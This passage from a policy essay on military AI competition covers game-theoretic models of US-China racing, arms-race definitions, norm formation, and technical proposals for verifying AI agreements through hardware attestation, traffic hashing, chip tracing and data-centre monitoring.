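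*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from the more pessimistic game. In its basic model of the United States and China, mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make the competition worse. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds risks that build up over time, such as misuse or the spread of dangerous systems. Root and Abraham and colleagues therefore agree with Katzke and Futerman that restraint would be rational if both sides shared a danger and took it seriously, but they are less willing to assume that governments already see such a danger.

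*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, disputes several of these assumptions. In it, James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces or build a perfect defence against them. A defender can use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks, and an attacker could never test the whole plan in advance. If he is right, coming second would be less disastrous, which would make restraint easier. But racing would also be less dangerous, because a rival that is sure of its deterrent has less reason to bomb a data centre, and this weakens the case for a trust dilemma.

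Karl Mueller adds that governments act on what they believe about AI. A leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to neutralise his missiles may attack. In the games above, *p* is also a belief about the rival, and it can start a race whether or not it is accurate.

Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states cannot count each other's AI as they once counted missiles. She argues that faster development could be safer if rivals could watch each other's progress. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because fierce competition tempts developers to cut corners. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all allow them to relax some safeguards if competitors do. Kreps concedes that openness creates its own prisoner's dilemma, since a state that discloses its progress may fall behind one that hides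 it. States would therefore seem to need some trust in each other before they adopted the openness that is supposed to build it.

If leaders came to fear a mutual race more than defeat, the game could change again and become Chicken. In Chicken, as Jervis explains, mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, but each still wants to exploit the other's restraint. Each side then tries to convince the other that it will never back down. A government in that position might exaggerate its commitment to racing, so warnings of catastrophe would not automatically produce restraint.

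All these arguments apply only if a state prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, which may not be true for ordinary military AI. The United States used Maven against Iran, and a promise by China to do without such a system would not have made Maven less useful there. If a state wants a system regardless of what its main rival does, the payoff from racing is above 3 in every case and trust makes no difference. Katzke and Futerman limit their claim to superintelligence and think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. The trust dilemma seems most plausible for systems whose failure would endanger both sides, and much less plausible for software that ranks targets or plans fuel deliveries.

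### Whether this is an arms race

Officials and journalists often call the competition an "AI arms race". Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, rejected the phrase. Like Horowitz, he regarded AI as an enabling technology, not a weapon. He also thought military spending on AI was far too small to count as an arms race. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of American defence research and development on AI in the 2020 financial year, roughly 0.7 percent of a Pentagon budget of more than $700 billion.

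Scharre used the definition of an arms race that the political scientist Michael Wallace proposed in 1979. It requires two or more rivals with roughly comparable capabilities to increase military spending abnormally fast at the same time because of pressure from each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25 percent.

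By that test, the United States and China were not in an arms race in 2025. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026), Chinese military spending rose 7.4 percent to an estimated $336 billion, while American spending fell 7.5 percent to $954 billion. SIPRI links the slower growth in world spending that year largely to a cut in American military aid, so the American decline does not mean that the Pentagon had lost interest in new weapons.

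The Pentagon's planned spending on AI, however, now exceeds Scharre's figure. For the 2027 financial year, it requested $29.5 billion for AI supercomputing (Edwards, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*, 2026). That alone is about 2 percent of the total request of $1.5 trillion, nearly three times the share in 2020. It also requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office for drones and other unmanned systems that had received $225.9 million the year before (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask*, 2026). Together, the two requests make up 5.6 percent of the total, but that overstates spending on AI because, according to Task & Purpose, the group's money would also pay for buying and maintaining all kinds of unmanned systems and training people to use them.

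Congress may also decline to fund most of the group's request. Only $1 billion of it was in the Pentagon's base budget (Breaking Defense, *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, 2026). The administration was counting on a special budget bill for much of its extra defence money, but senators doubted there would be another, Novelly reported in June (*‘A terrible risk’*, 2026). The draft bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* would add $3 billion for the group, which is many times what it had before but a small fraction of the request.

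Spending may be the wrong measure. An armed force can license a model that private investors have already paid to develop, as the Pentagon did with Claude, and the investment never appears in a defence budget. Scharre recognised that private companies did most of the spending on AI, but he argued that counting it would make the word "arms" even less appropriate. That argument is weaker now that general commercial models have helped to choose targets in a war. The phrase "arms race" is still misleading, because it suggests that states could count the arms and agree on a limit. "Security dilemma", the term Scharre prefers, is a better description.

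Scharre feared that a state trying to field AI before its rivals would cut testing, and he gave the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors, as a precedent. Under schedule pressure, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow effect, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members. The programme's manager said that "meeting a funding deadline was more important" than finishing the tests. Because the deadline came from a budget, the case is only indirect evidence about foreign rivalry. It shows that armed forces will skip tests when they are short of time, and a rival's progress is another reason to feel short of time.

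His other worry was a competition in speed. If one side's machines react faster than people can, the other side has to automate as well, and commanders on both sides may lose the ability to stop a clash from escalating. High-speed trading programs have caused sudden market crashes in this way. Financial regulators responded with automatic trading halts, but no regulator can impose a halt on two armies, so they would have to agree on one themselves.

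### How agreements become weak

Governments are reluctant to give up AI because they do not yet know how much it will be worth in war. Suppose a state values a treaty against self-targeting drones at 2, because its rivals would give them up too. The drones could be worth either 0 or 6, with equal probability. Their expected value is 3, so the state refuses to sign. If it knew the drones were useless, it would sign. In the meantime, it may accept a promise that requires it to give up nothing, such as one to train the people who operate the drones.

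Uncertainty can also help negotiators. A state that doesn't know whether it will lead or fall behind has a reason to want limits on whoever leads. But uncertainty helps most before any state thinks it is ahead, and the states whose consent matters most for limits on military AI are those that expect to gain most from it.

When states decide by consensus, the agreed text can be no stricter than the most reluctant state will accept. Diplomats call this the lowest common denominator. Suppose one country would accept a rule requiring ten minutes to check each target, another would accept two minutes, and a third would reject any minimum. The only text all three can sign has no minimum. It will probably call for "appropriate" human judgment, which each country can interpret as it likes.

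Issue linkage, in which one dispute spills into another, weakens agreements further. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan. AI has so many uses that it is linked to many more disputes than nuclear weapons are. A discussion of targeting software can turn into an argument about export controls on chips or access to commercial models. Negotiators who want to protect an agreement from these disputes tend to remove any provision that touches on them, which often leaves a text too general to limit anyone.

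Linking issues can sometimes produce a stronger deal, for example when one side gives way on trade in return for a military limit. But it also gives each side something to threaten. Jervis recalls that Charles de Gaulle got his way by threatening to break up the Common Market, which his partners valued too much to lose. Jervis recommends dividing a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can see whether the other has kept its word before risking more. That is difficult when a limit on one military use of a model may affect the civilian industry that supplies the model.

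### Norms that armed forces make and break

Armed forces keep using AI while diplomats negotiate, and Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that this use can itself create norms. Most research on norms, including Finnemore and Sikkink's, starts with campaigners and public debate, but Bode and Huelss look at how states develop, test and use weapons. If officers routinely accept a certain amount of human involvement, that amount can come to seem normal and appropriate, even if no government has defended it in public. Armed forces may therefore settle what human control means in practice before diplomats try to define it.

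Israel's war in Gaza suggests how this could happen. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, reported on an Israeli system called Lavender, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They also said that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It said the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

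If the officers' account is accurate, and other armies come to regard 20 seconds as a normal check, "human control" will mean very little. But the army's denial suggests that it expected people to disapprove of letting software choose whom to kill, just as the American excuses for keeping land mines in Korea suggested that the United States expected disapproval. A practice becomes a norm only when others accept it, and when states condemn an act, they can strengthen the norm against it.

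In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between drones and their pilots, so engineers have given some drones software that can complete an attack alone. A unit that insisted on a live link would lose drones and perhaps the position it was defending. In terms of the games above, the payoff for restraint against a racer has fallen, and soldiers feel the loss within hours. In the attack near Bakhmut, drones apparently went further and chose their own targets. Other armed forces can now study both methods, and a government that wants to ban the more autonomous one will have to persuade them to give up something that has worked in battle.

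War can also destroy a norm that states have already written into law. After German submarines sank merchant ships without warning in the First World War, the naval powers agreed on rules in 1930 and confirmed them in the London Protocol of 1936. With narrow exceptions, a submarine could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the passengers and crew in a place of safety. More than forty states, including Germany, accepted the rule. Because it was also clear and protected civilians, most research on norms suggests it should have succeeded.

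The rule began to fail on the first day of Britain's war with Germany, 3 September 1939, when a German submarine torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. Germany abandoned the rule altogether within months. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan a few hours after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. Obeying the rule meant surfacing beside a ship that might have a gun and a radio, and a submarine had almost no room for survivors. It also meant giving up surprise, on which most of a submarine's value against trade depended. After the war the Nuremberg tribunal found that the German admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the protocol, but it did not base his sentence on those breaches, partly because Britain and the United States had fought in a similar way.

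Some rules held in the same war. The European powers had large stocks of poison gas but did not use it against one another on the battlefield. Jeffrey Legro, in *Which Norms Matter?* (1997), attributed the difference to the cultures of armed forces. Germany's navy saw the submarine as a weapon against merchant shipping, whereas most armies disliked gas and had not built their plans around it.

If Legro is right, the timing of a norm on AI matters as much as its wording. A rule that every drone must keep a live link to its pilot resembles the submarine rule, because it would hamper an army most when the enemy is jamming and the army most needs the drone. Such a rule would have a better chance in armed forces that do not yet rely on drones that can finish an attack alone, but the forces fighting in Ukraine may already rely on them.

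## Checking compliance without exposing secrets

Suppose an army accepted a rule that all its drones must keep a live link to a pilot. Its rivals would want proof, and the surest way to get it would be to inspect the drones' software. But a rival that studied the software would also learn more about how to jam or fool the drones. So the army might refuse the inspection even if it was following the rule.

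### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why states so often refuse to let rivals inspect their arms. An agreement could often give two rivals the same balance of power for less money. The usual explanation for why they don't agree is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its honesty can let the other side in to look.

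Arms control can fail because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who checks a base for banned missiles also finds out how to attack the base and what else is kept there. An agreement therefore needs monitoring thorough enough that a state expects to be caught if it cheats, but limited enough that the monitoring state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it learns. If no level of monitoring meets both requirements, the states cannot reach an agreement.

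States can sometimes avoid the problem by relying on their own spies and satellites, an arrangement Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal. In an open deal, the inspected state admits inspectors or hands over information. In their mathematical model, an open deal would always be possible if inspections revealed compliance and nothing else, however tempting it was to cheat and however fast a state could build the weapon. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once, so it would be no worse off than if it had never made the deal.

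This is encouraging for AI, because engineers can try to design checks that reveal less. But the model assumes that arming is a waste for the two states taken together, which is doubtful for software that an army also wants to use against somebody else.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods of history. In one, after the Gulf War, the United States wanted assurance that Iraq had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors until the invasion of 2003. Drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein was protecting himself. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors had to search them, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. The CIA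 had penetrated earlier inspection teams and was helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq had weapons to hide.

Coe and Vaynman add that Iraq would have let inspectors go anywhere if it had not feared what else they might learn. This seems too strong, because by their own account Iraq planned to restart its programmes once sanctions ended, and permanent inspections would have got in the way.

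Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear about any new one from its own sources, so the naval treaties did without inspectors. Aircraft were harder to monitor, because a factory that made airliners could soon make bombers. Inspectors could have watched the factories, as Allied inspectors had done in defeated Germany, but Britain objected that they would discover how little war material it had. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". Britain had promised to protect France from German attack, and ministers feared that France would stop believing the promise if it learned of the shortage.

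During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which could evade satellites by moving at night. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections at any time and in any place. The Soviets refused. American officials eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal either, since Soviet inspectors would have seen stealth technology and industrial processes. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 used narrower checks. At a missile factory, for example, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes equipment that measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the SS-25, which looked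 the same from outside.

The rivalries in these three tests account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries, so the trade-off has clearly mattered. It is harder to say how often the trade-off was decisive, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can always object that inspections would expose its secrets.

### Distinguishability and integration

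The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) explains the difference with two variables. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop it, where and how they deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. When distinguishability is low, states need more monitoring to detect cheating.

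Integration is how widely and deeply a technology is built into armed forces and the civilian economy. It tends to rise as the technology gets cheaper and gains more uses. When integration is high, each inspection exposes more information. An inspector in a uranium enrichment plant learns about the nuclear industry and little else, whereas an inspector in a drone factory may learn the weak points of several military drones and the trade secrets behind commercial ones.

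The two variables give four combinations.

| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | Best prospects: states need little monitoring, and it exposes little. Example: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects: states need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them. Example: nuclear technology |
| **High integration** | Modest prospects: states watch from a distance or restrict where inspectors go. Examples: warships and aircraft | "Dead zone": the inspections that states need would expose too much. Examples: cyber weapons, and satellites since 1970 |

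To test this, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, from early firearms to hypersonic vehicles. They wrote case studies of each and graded it high or low on both variables. Then they looked at whether states had agreed on limits, how those states had checked compliance, and what negotiators had said about the difficulties. Some technologies changed grade over time, which gave 29 episodes. In their judgment, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

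Five of the episodes fall in the dead zone: cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement reached in any of them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no system for verifying compliance.

These results deserve some caution. Vaynman and Volpe defined the variables, graded the cases and judged the outcomes themselves. Motor vehicles are also weak evidence, since governments have shown little interest in limiting them by treaty. More important here, they left out technologies like electricity, which improve weapons without being weapons. Horowitz describes AI in just this way, so under their rule AI as a whole might not have qualified for the data set. They explain that including such technologies would have made the theory look even stronger, since no treaty limits them, but that states also have little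 to gain from limiting them. The same may be true of much military AI, in which case even perfect inspections would not produce an agreement.

A technology can also leave the zone it started in. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a freeze on ballistic missiles, partly because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space flights. By the early 1970s its missiles were in underground silos, while its space rockets had become bigger and flew from well-known sites. The two countries then agreed on limits without inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute the success to better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe attribute it mainly to the change in the rockets, because American intelligence had already found the main Soviet space facilities by 1962 but couldn't tell what they were for. Jane Vaynman co-wrote both papers, so the two explanations don't come from rival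 camps, but the difference matters for AI. States should invest in better sensors if satellites made the agreement possible, but if the rockets did, states would have to make their military AI look different from civilian AI, which they have few reasons to do.

### Why nuclear inspections worked and satellite talks failed

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to distinguish. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and a 1963 American intelligence estimate described the early stages of a plutonium weapons programme as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 nevertheless let states without nuclear weapons produce enriched uranium and plutonium, provided that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency could check what happened to them.

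Vaynman and Volpe argue that states accepted these inspections because nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from other technology. Even with full access to a reactor, an inspector learns almost nothing about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but their concern was limited to the nuclear industry. They also thought Moscow would have less reason to attack if inspections confirmed that West Germany was not building a bomb.

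Space technology, by contrast, became harder to inspect without exposing secrets. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections. In the 1970s both countries developed spacecraft that could dock with satellites, either to repair them or to wreck them. Armies, shipping firms and surveyors also came to rely on satellites, so inspecting them would have exposed much more.

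In 1978 the Carter administration began talks with the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons. The Soviets repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was a civilian craft but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. They also feared that weapons might be hidden on Soviet satellites. The talks made little progress. Bad relations can't be the whole explanation, because the same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on long-range missiles in June 1979, and the talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December.

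On 31 March 1984, the Reagan administration described both halves of the problem in a report to Congress. It argued that it was "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons because some systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might help in principle, but disclosing the information could "create an unacceptable risk". Vaynman and Volpe treat the report as direct evidence for their theory, and it does match closely. However, the administration was also developing an anti-satellite missile, which it tested against a satellite in 1985, so it had good reason to emphasize how hard a ban would be to verify.

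### A toy model of monitoring

Invented payoffs help show how the two variables combine. As in the games between rivals described earlier, each state gets 3 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. A state that cheats undetected gets 4. If the other state detects the cheating, both race and each get 1.

Let *m* be the amount of monitoring. Monitoring detects cheating with probability *am* and harms each state by *bm* through exposed secrets, whether or not anyone cheats. Here *a* is how much each unit of monitoring raises the chance of detection, so it rises with distinguishability. The harm from the secrets each unit exposes is *b*, which rises with integration.

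Monitoring lowers a state's payoff by *bm* whether or not it cheats, so this loss doesn't affect the choice to cheat. Before subtracting it, a state that cheats gets 4 with probability 1 − *am* and 1 with probability *am*, an average of 4 − 3*am*. An honest state gets 3, so monitoring deters cheating if *am* is at least 1/3. The deal must also be at least as good as a race, so 3 − *bm* must be at least 1, and *bm* can be at most 2. The least monitoring that deters cheating is *m* = 1/(3*a*), which lowers the payoff by *b*/(3*a*). This loss is at most 2 only if *b*/*a* is at most 6.

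The table gives one illustrative technology for each of Vaynman and Volpe's combinations.

| Technology | *a* | *b* | *b*/*a* | Monitoring needed | Cost to each state | Value of the deal to each state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missile | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.17 | 2.83 |
| Warship | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 2.17 |
| Nuclear plant | 0.05 | 0.1 | 2 | 6.67 | 0.67 | 2.33 |
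| Military AI | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 | −0.33 |

AI needs four times as much monitoring as the missile, and each unit of monitoring costs five times as much. The total cost is therefore 20 times as high, and both states would rather race and receive a payoff of 1 each. The warship and the nuclear plant each have only one of these two problems, and a deal is still possible in both cases.

Suppose engineers find a way to check AI that exposes half as much. Then *b* falls to 0.25, *b*/*a* falls to 5, and the deal is worth 1.33, slightly better than racing. If *b* fell to zero, a deal would be possible however much a state could gain by cheating, which is a simple version of Coe and Vaynman's result. But an invention that doubles both *a* and *b* changes nothing, because the ratio stays at 10, so a better sensor helps only if it improves detection more than it improves spying.

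The model treats exposed secrets simply as a loss, while in Coe and Vaynman's version exposing them can tempt the monitoring state to attack. It also assumes that a state that cheats gains nothing before it is caught, which may be optimistic if a state can break the agreement in an afternoon.

### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe expect that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". They think military systems will look like civilian ones from the outside, and any evidence of their purpose will be in the code. States will refuse to show the code, because it could reveal how other weapons and commercial products work.

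This treats AI as a single thing, but *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) finds that distinguishability varies a lot across four stages in the development and use of general models.

The first stage is inputs: data, algorithms and computing power. An outsider can learn little from these about a system's purpose. The chips that run a climate model can also run a simulation of a war, and algorithms are even less revealing. Computing power is the most promising of the three, since chips and data centres are physical objects. Data can sometimes reveal a purpose. Developers train a general model on a large, mixed collection of text and images, then fine-tune it on a smaller set chosen for particular tasks. If that smaller set consists of labelled photographs of missile launchers, the purpose is fairly clear. But for an outsider to check this, a government would have to hand over the photographs,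 which would also show how good its satellites are.

The second stage is capabilities, where military and civilian uses become harder to distinguish as models become more general. A model that helps doctors with diagnoses could help medics sort the wounded on a battlefield. Hickey suggests a "Digital Treaty on Open Skies", named after an agreement that let states fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. States would test each other's models to see what they can do. For models already open to the public, this would reveal few secrets. But the general models of late 2026 can do most of the tasks that would worry a rival, so a test may show that a model can rank targets without showing whether any army has used it to do so.

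The third stage is checking use cases, which is easier when hardware is involved. The American Aegis system can intercept short- and medium-range missiles but is much less use against longer-range ones. Hickey argues that the United States could therefore deploy it against Iran without seeming to threaten Russia's missiles. It is harder to tell what software alone is for. The army described earlier uses one model for translation, supply planning, target ranking and drone guidance. An inspector could look at the drone's camera, motor and warhead, but the target-ranking tool may run on the same servers as the one that plans fuel deliveries, so inspecting the servers might not reveal it. Decision-support systems are therefore probably the hardest military AI to check, and the CCW experts left them out.

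The last stage is deployment. Hickey judged in 2024 that improvements in civilian models did very little to improve military ones, because armed forces had hardly begun to use general models. That judgment is out of date now that Central Command has used Claude in a war. If most civilian progress carries over to military models, a rival has reason to worry about every new commercial model, whatever its developer intends.

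### Why a software update can undo an inspection

INF inspectors counted missiles, checked their serial numbers and watched crews destroy them. Hickey points out that software, unlike a destroyed missile, can be changed after an inspection, so it would be difficult to confirm that a weapon still uses the model that inspectors saw.

Suppose an inspector examines a drone on Monday and finds that it cannot attack without a pilot's approval. She records a hash of its software, a short code computed from the whole file. If anyone alters the file, the hash almost certainly changes. On Tuesday the army installs a version that attacks alone. If the inspector comes back on Wednesday, the hash won't match and she will know something has changed. But if the army reinstalls Monday's version before she arrives, the hash will match and she won't detect the switch.

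Even an honest army has to update its drones to fix faults and cope with new jamming, and each legitimate update also changes the hash. Inspectors would have to examine every new version or accept that their earlier results no longer apply. An army can also change what some systems do without changing the model file or its hash, by giving the model new instructions or switching off a setting that requires approval.

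One possible solution is for the machine to keep a continuous record. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a civilian design like this for agencies that use AI to assess funding applications. A protected part of the processor certifies which model, scoring rules and instructions it loaded, and the certificate goes into a log that nobody can alter without leaving traces. An outsider can compare the certificate with a list of approved versions without seeing the model. Because the certificate also covers the instructions, it would catch some changes that a hash of the model misses.

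Using this design in a weapon raises two difficulties. The certificate is only as trustworthy as the company that made the processor, and neither the United States nor China is likely to rely on a chip from the other's suppliers. The log also covers only the machines that keep it, so a drone without a log could run anything.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closer to what a drone treaty would need. It suggests that states might use special hardware to prove to each other that their drones require a human in the loop "in some sense". The hardware could prove only what the treaty specified. If a treaty required a person to press a button, the hardware might prove that someone pressed it, but not that the person had looked at the target.

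*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents keep a fuller log, recording inputs, the tools an agent uses, its outputs and its reasoning, including the plans it rejected. Investigators could then reconstruct what an agent did and why. Such a log would be extremely useful to an army after a mistaken strike, but it would also contain the army's intelligence, plans and reasons for choosing targets, which the army most wants to hide from a rival. An army might keep the log for its own investigators, or perhaps show it to an ally.

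### Watching chips and data centres

Most technical proposals of 2025 and 2026 concern the large data centres where companies train the most capable models, since these are easier to see. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a state uses such centres. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. Baker and colleagues think all six could eventually work and that each could provide meaningful evidence by itself.

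The methods that rely on people need little new technology, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods are further off, and many of the devices they need do not exist yet. Some chips already have security features of the right general kind, but Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress.

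Finding data centres is the part of verification with the most evidence behind it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for verifying agreements on AI and looked for the point at which each stops working. A data centre that draws more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every centre above that size and missed all four smaller ones. A centre with 1,000 of these chips has cooling equipment like that on hospitals and hotels, and one with 100 fits into a shipping container.

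Investigators can also trace the chips, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends over searching for secret data centres. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which is still enough for several very large secret projects. New chips are easier to trace because only a few companies can make them and inspectors could follow each one from the factory.

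Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden data centres are the first problem likely to become unmanageable as developers learn to do more with fewer chips. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study using public images. Intelligence agencies may do better, but no one in the study was trying to hide a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten believe a state that tried might conceal a centre with 10,000 chips and possibly, with difficulty, one with 100,000.

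Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they have to find out what it does without seeing the owner's secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device that would sit on every cable between the data centre and the outside world, compute a hash of all the traffic, and send only the hashes to the inspectors. The owner would keep the traffic itself. Later the inspectors could pick some hashes at random and require the owner to produce the matching data in a secure facility. Machines there would check the data against what the owner had declared, without showing it to the inspectors.

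The hashes commit the owner to one version of the data, since altered data would no longer match them. Inspectors need to check only a small part of it. If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The device would also scramble the timing of messages and certain technical fields, where an owner might hide a secret message. The owner could watch the cable that carries the hashes to confirm that nothing else was leaving.

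In the toy model, the device is meant to raise *a* while keeping *b* low. It is only a design so far, but Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months. The design assumes that somebody also guards the building against hidden transmitters. Others would still have to work out how to replay AI computations exactly and how to find undeclared data centres.

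If such methods fail, a treaty could require states to switch the chips off. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would first have inspectors monitor the chips, for example through their power use, heat and network traffic. It compares this monitoring to the START I treaty, under which the superpowers shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. If inspectors still could not verify what some hardware was doing, its owner would have to switch it off. Inspectors can easily verify that a data centre is switched off, but the rule would stop the centre's civilian work too, so states would probably accept it only if they greatly feared what the chips might otherwise do.

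### Training is easier to see than use

These proposals make Vaynman and Volpe's forecast look too pessimistic for large training runs. Such a run needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity for months, and engineers have plausible ideas for checking it without exposing secrets. The forecast still looks about right for military use.

Baker and colleagues limit their methods to projects that use thousands of chips for several months. The army in the earlier example does no training on that scale. It licenses a finished model and runs a compressed copy on a small chip in its drone. Even if the army's rivals could monitor training perfectly, they would learn only that the commercial developer had trained a model, which the developer had already advertised.

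The traffic device could in principle also record military use, if the army sent its questions to a monitored data centre. The hashed records would then include its requests to rank targets. But to answer a challenge, the army would have to let a verification facility process its target lists. Few armies would agree to that during a war, and they could avoid the monitoring by running the model on a small system of their own.

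Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, see a more basic difficulty. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can repeat, such as neutron counts, but AI has no equivalent. Nobody can examine a military model and establish that it won't make a decision that leads to catastrophic escalation. They suggest that monitoring only the computing power used specifically for military AI might be more acceptable than monitoring all AI, and they call for research on whether computing power reliably indicates military risk. But inspectors would first have to know which computing power was military. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that a single cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes.

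Daley applies the trade-off to a modest agreement in which the United States and China would declare their largest training runs in advance. Even under this agreement, records of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could combine them with satellite images and job advertisements to work out much more. The rival could also store the records and analyse them later with better AI. A state that fears this will share less, which leaves its rival less certain and more inclined to demand access. In Daley's view, better monitoring technology can therefore make agreement harder, as when *a* and *b* rise together in the toy model.

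Daley proposes designing checks that keep evidence of compliance separate from everything else, and letting the inspected state confirm what information left the building. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce leaks in six limited verification tasks. But as Daley acknowledges, nobody has shown that this would work across a whole agreement against a hostile state. Highly capable AI might also help a cheating state defeat the checks, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats as a serious possibility.

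Even with good verification technology, governments would have to decide how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that each number reflected how much doubt a government was willing to accept, not a scientific calculation. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, which would have needed inspections.

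As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do instead of what they own. Outsiders would then look at the effects of an action, without inspecting any software. The drawback, as they admit, is that nobody can respond until the damage is done. This approach suits a rule against bombing hospitals, since a destroyed hospital is hard to hide. It suits a rule on how long officers must spend checking each target much less well, because a hurried strike and a careful one can leave identical wreckage.

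## Companies, chips and freely copied models

Even a rule about how officers use targeting software depends on companies. An army can promise that its officers will check every target, but a commercial developer writes the software, and the same developer or a competitor may supply the other side. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and those states apply it to companies through their own laws. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to ban everyone on its territory from doing what the convention bans the state from doing. This works reasonably well for chemicals, which stay in one country unless somebody ships them, but a model that a company publishes in one country is available worldwide within hours.

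### From the laboratory to the battlefield

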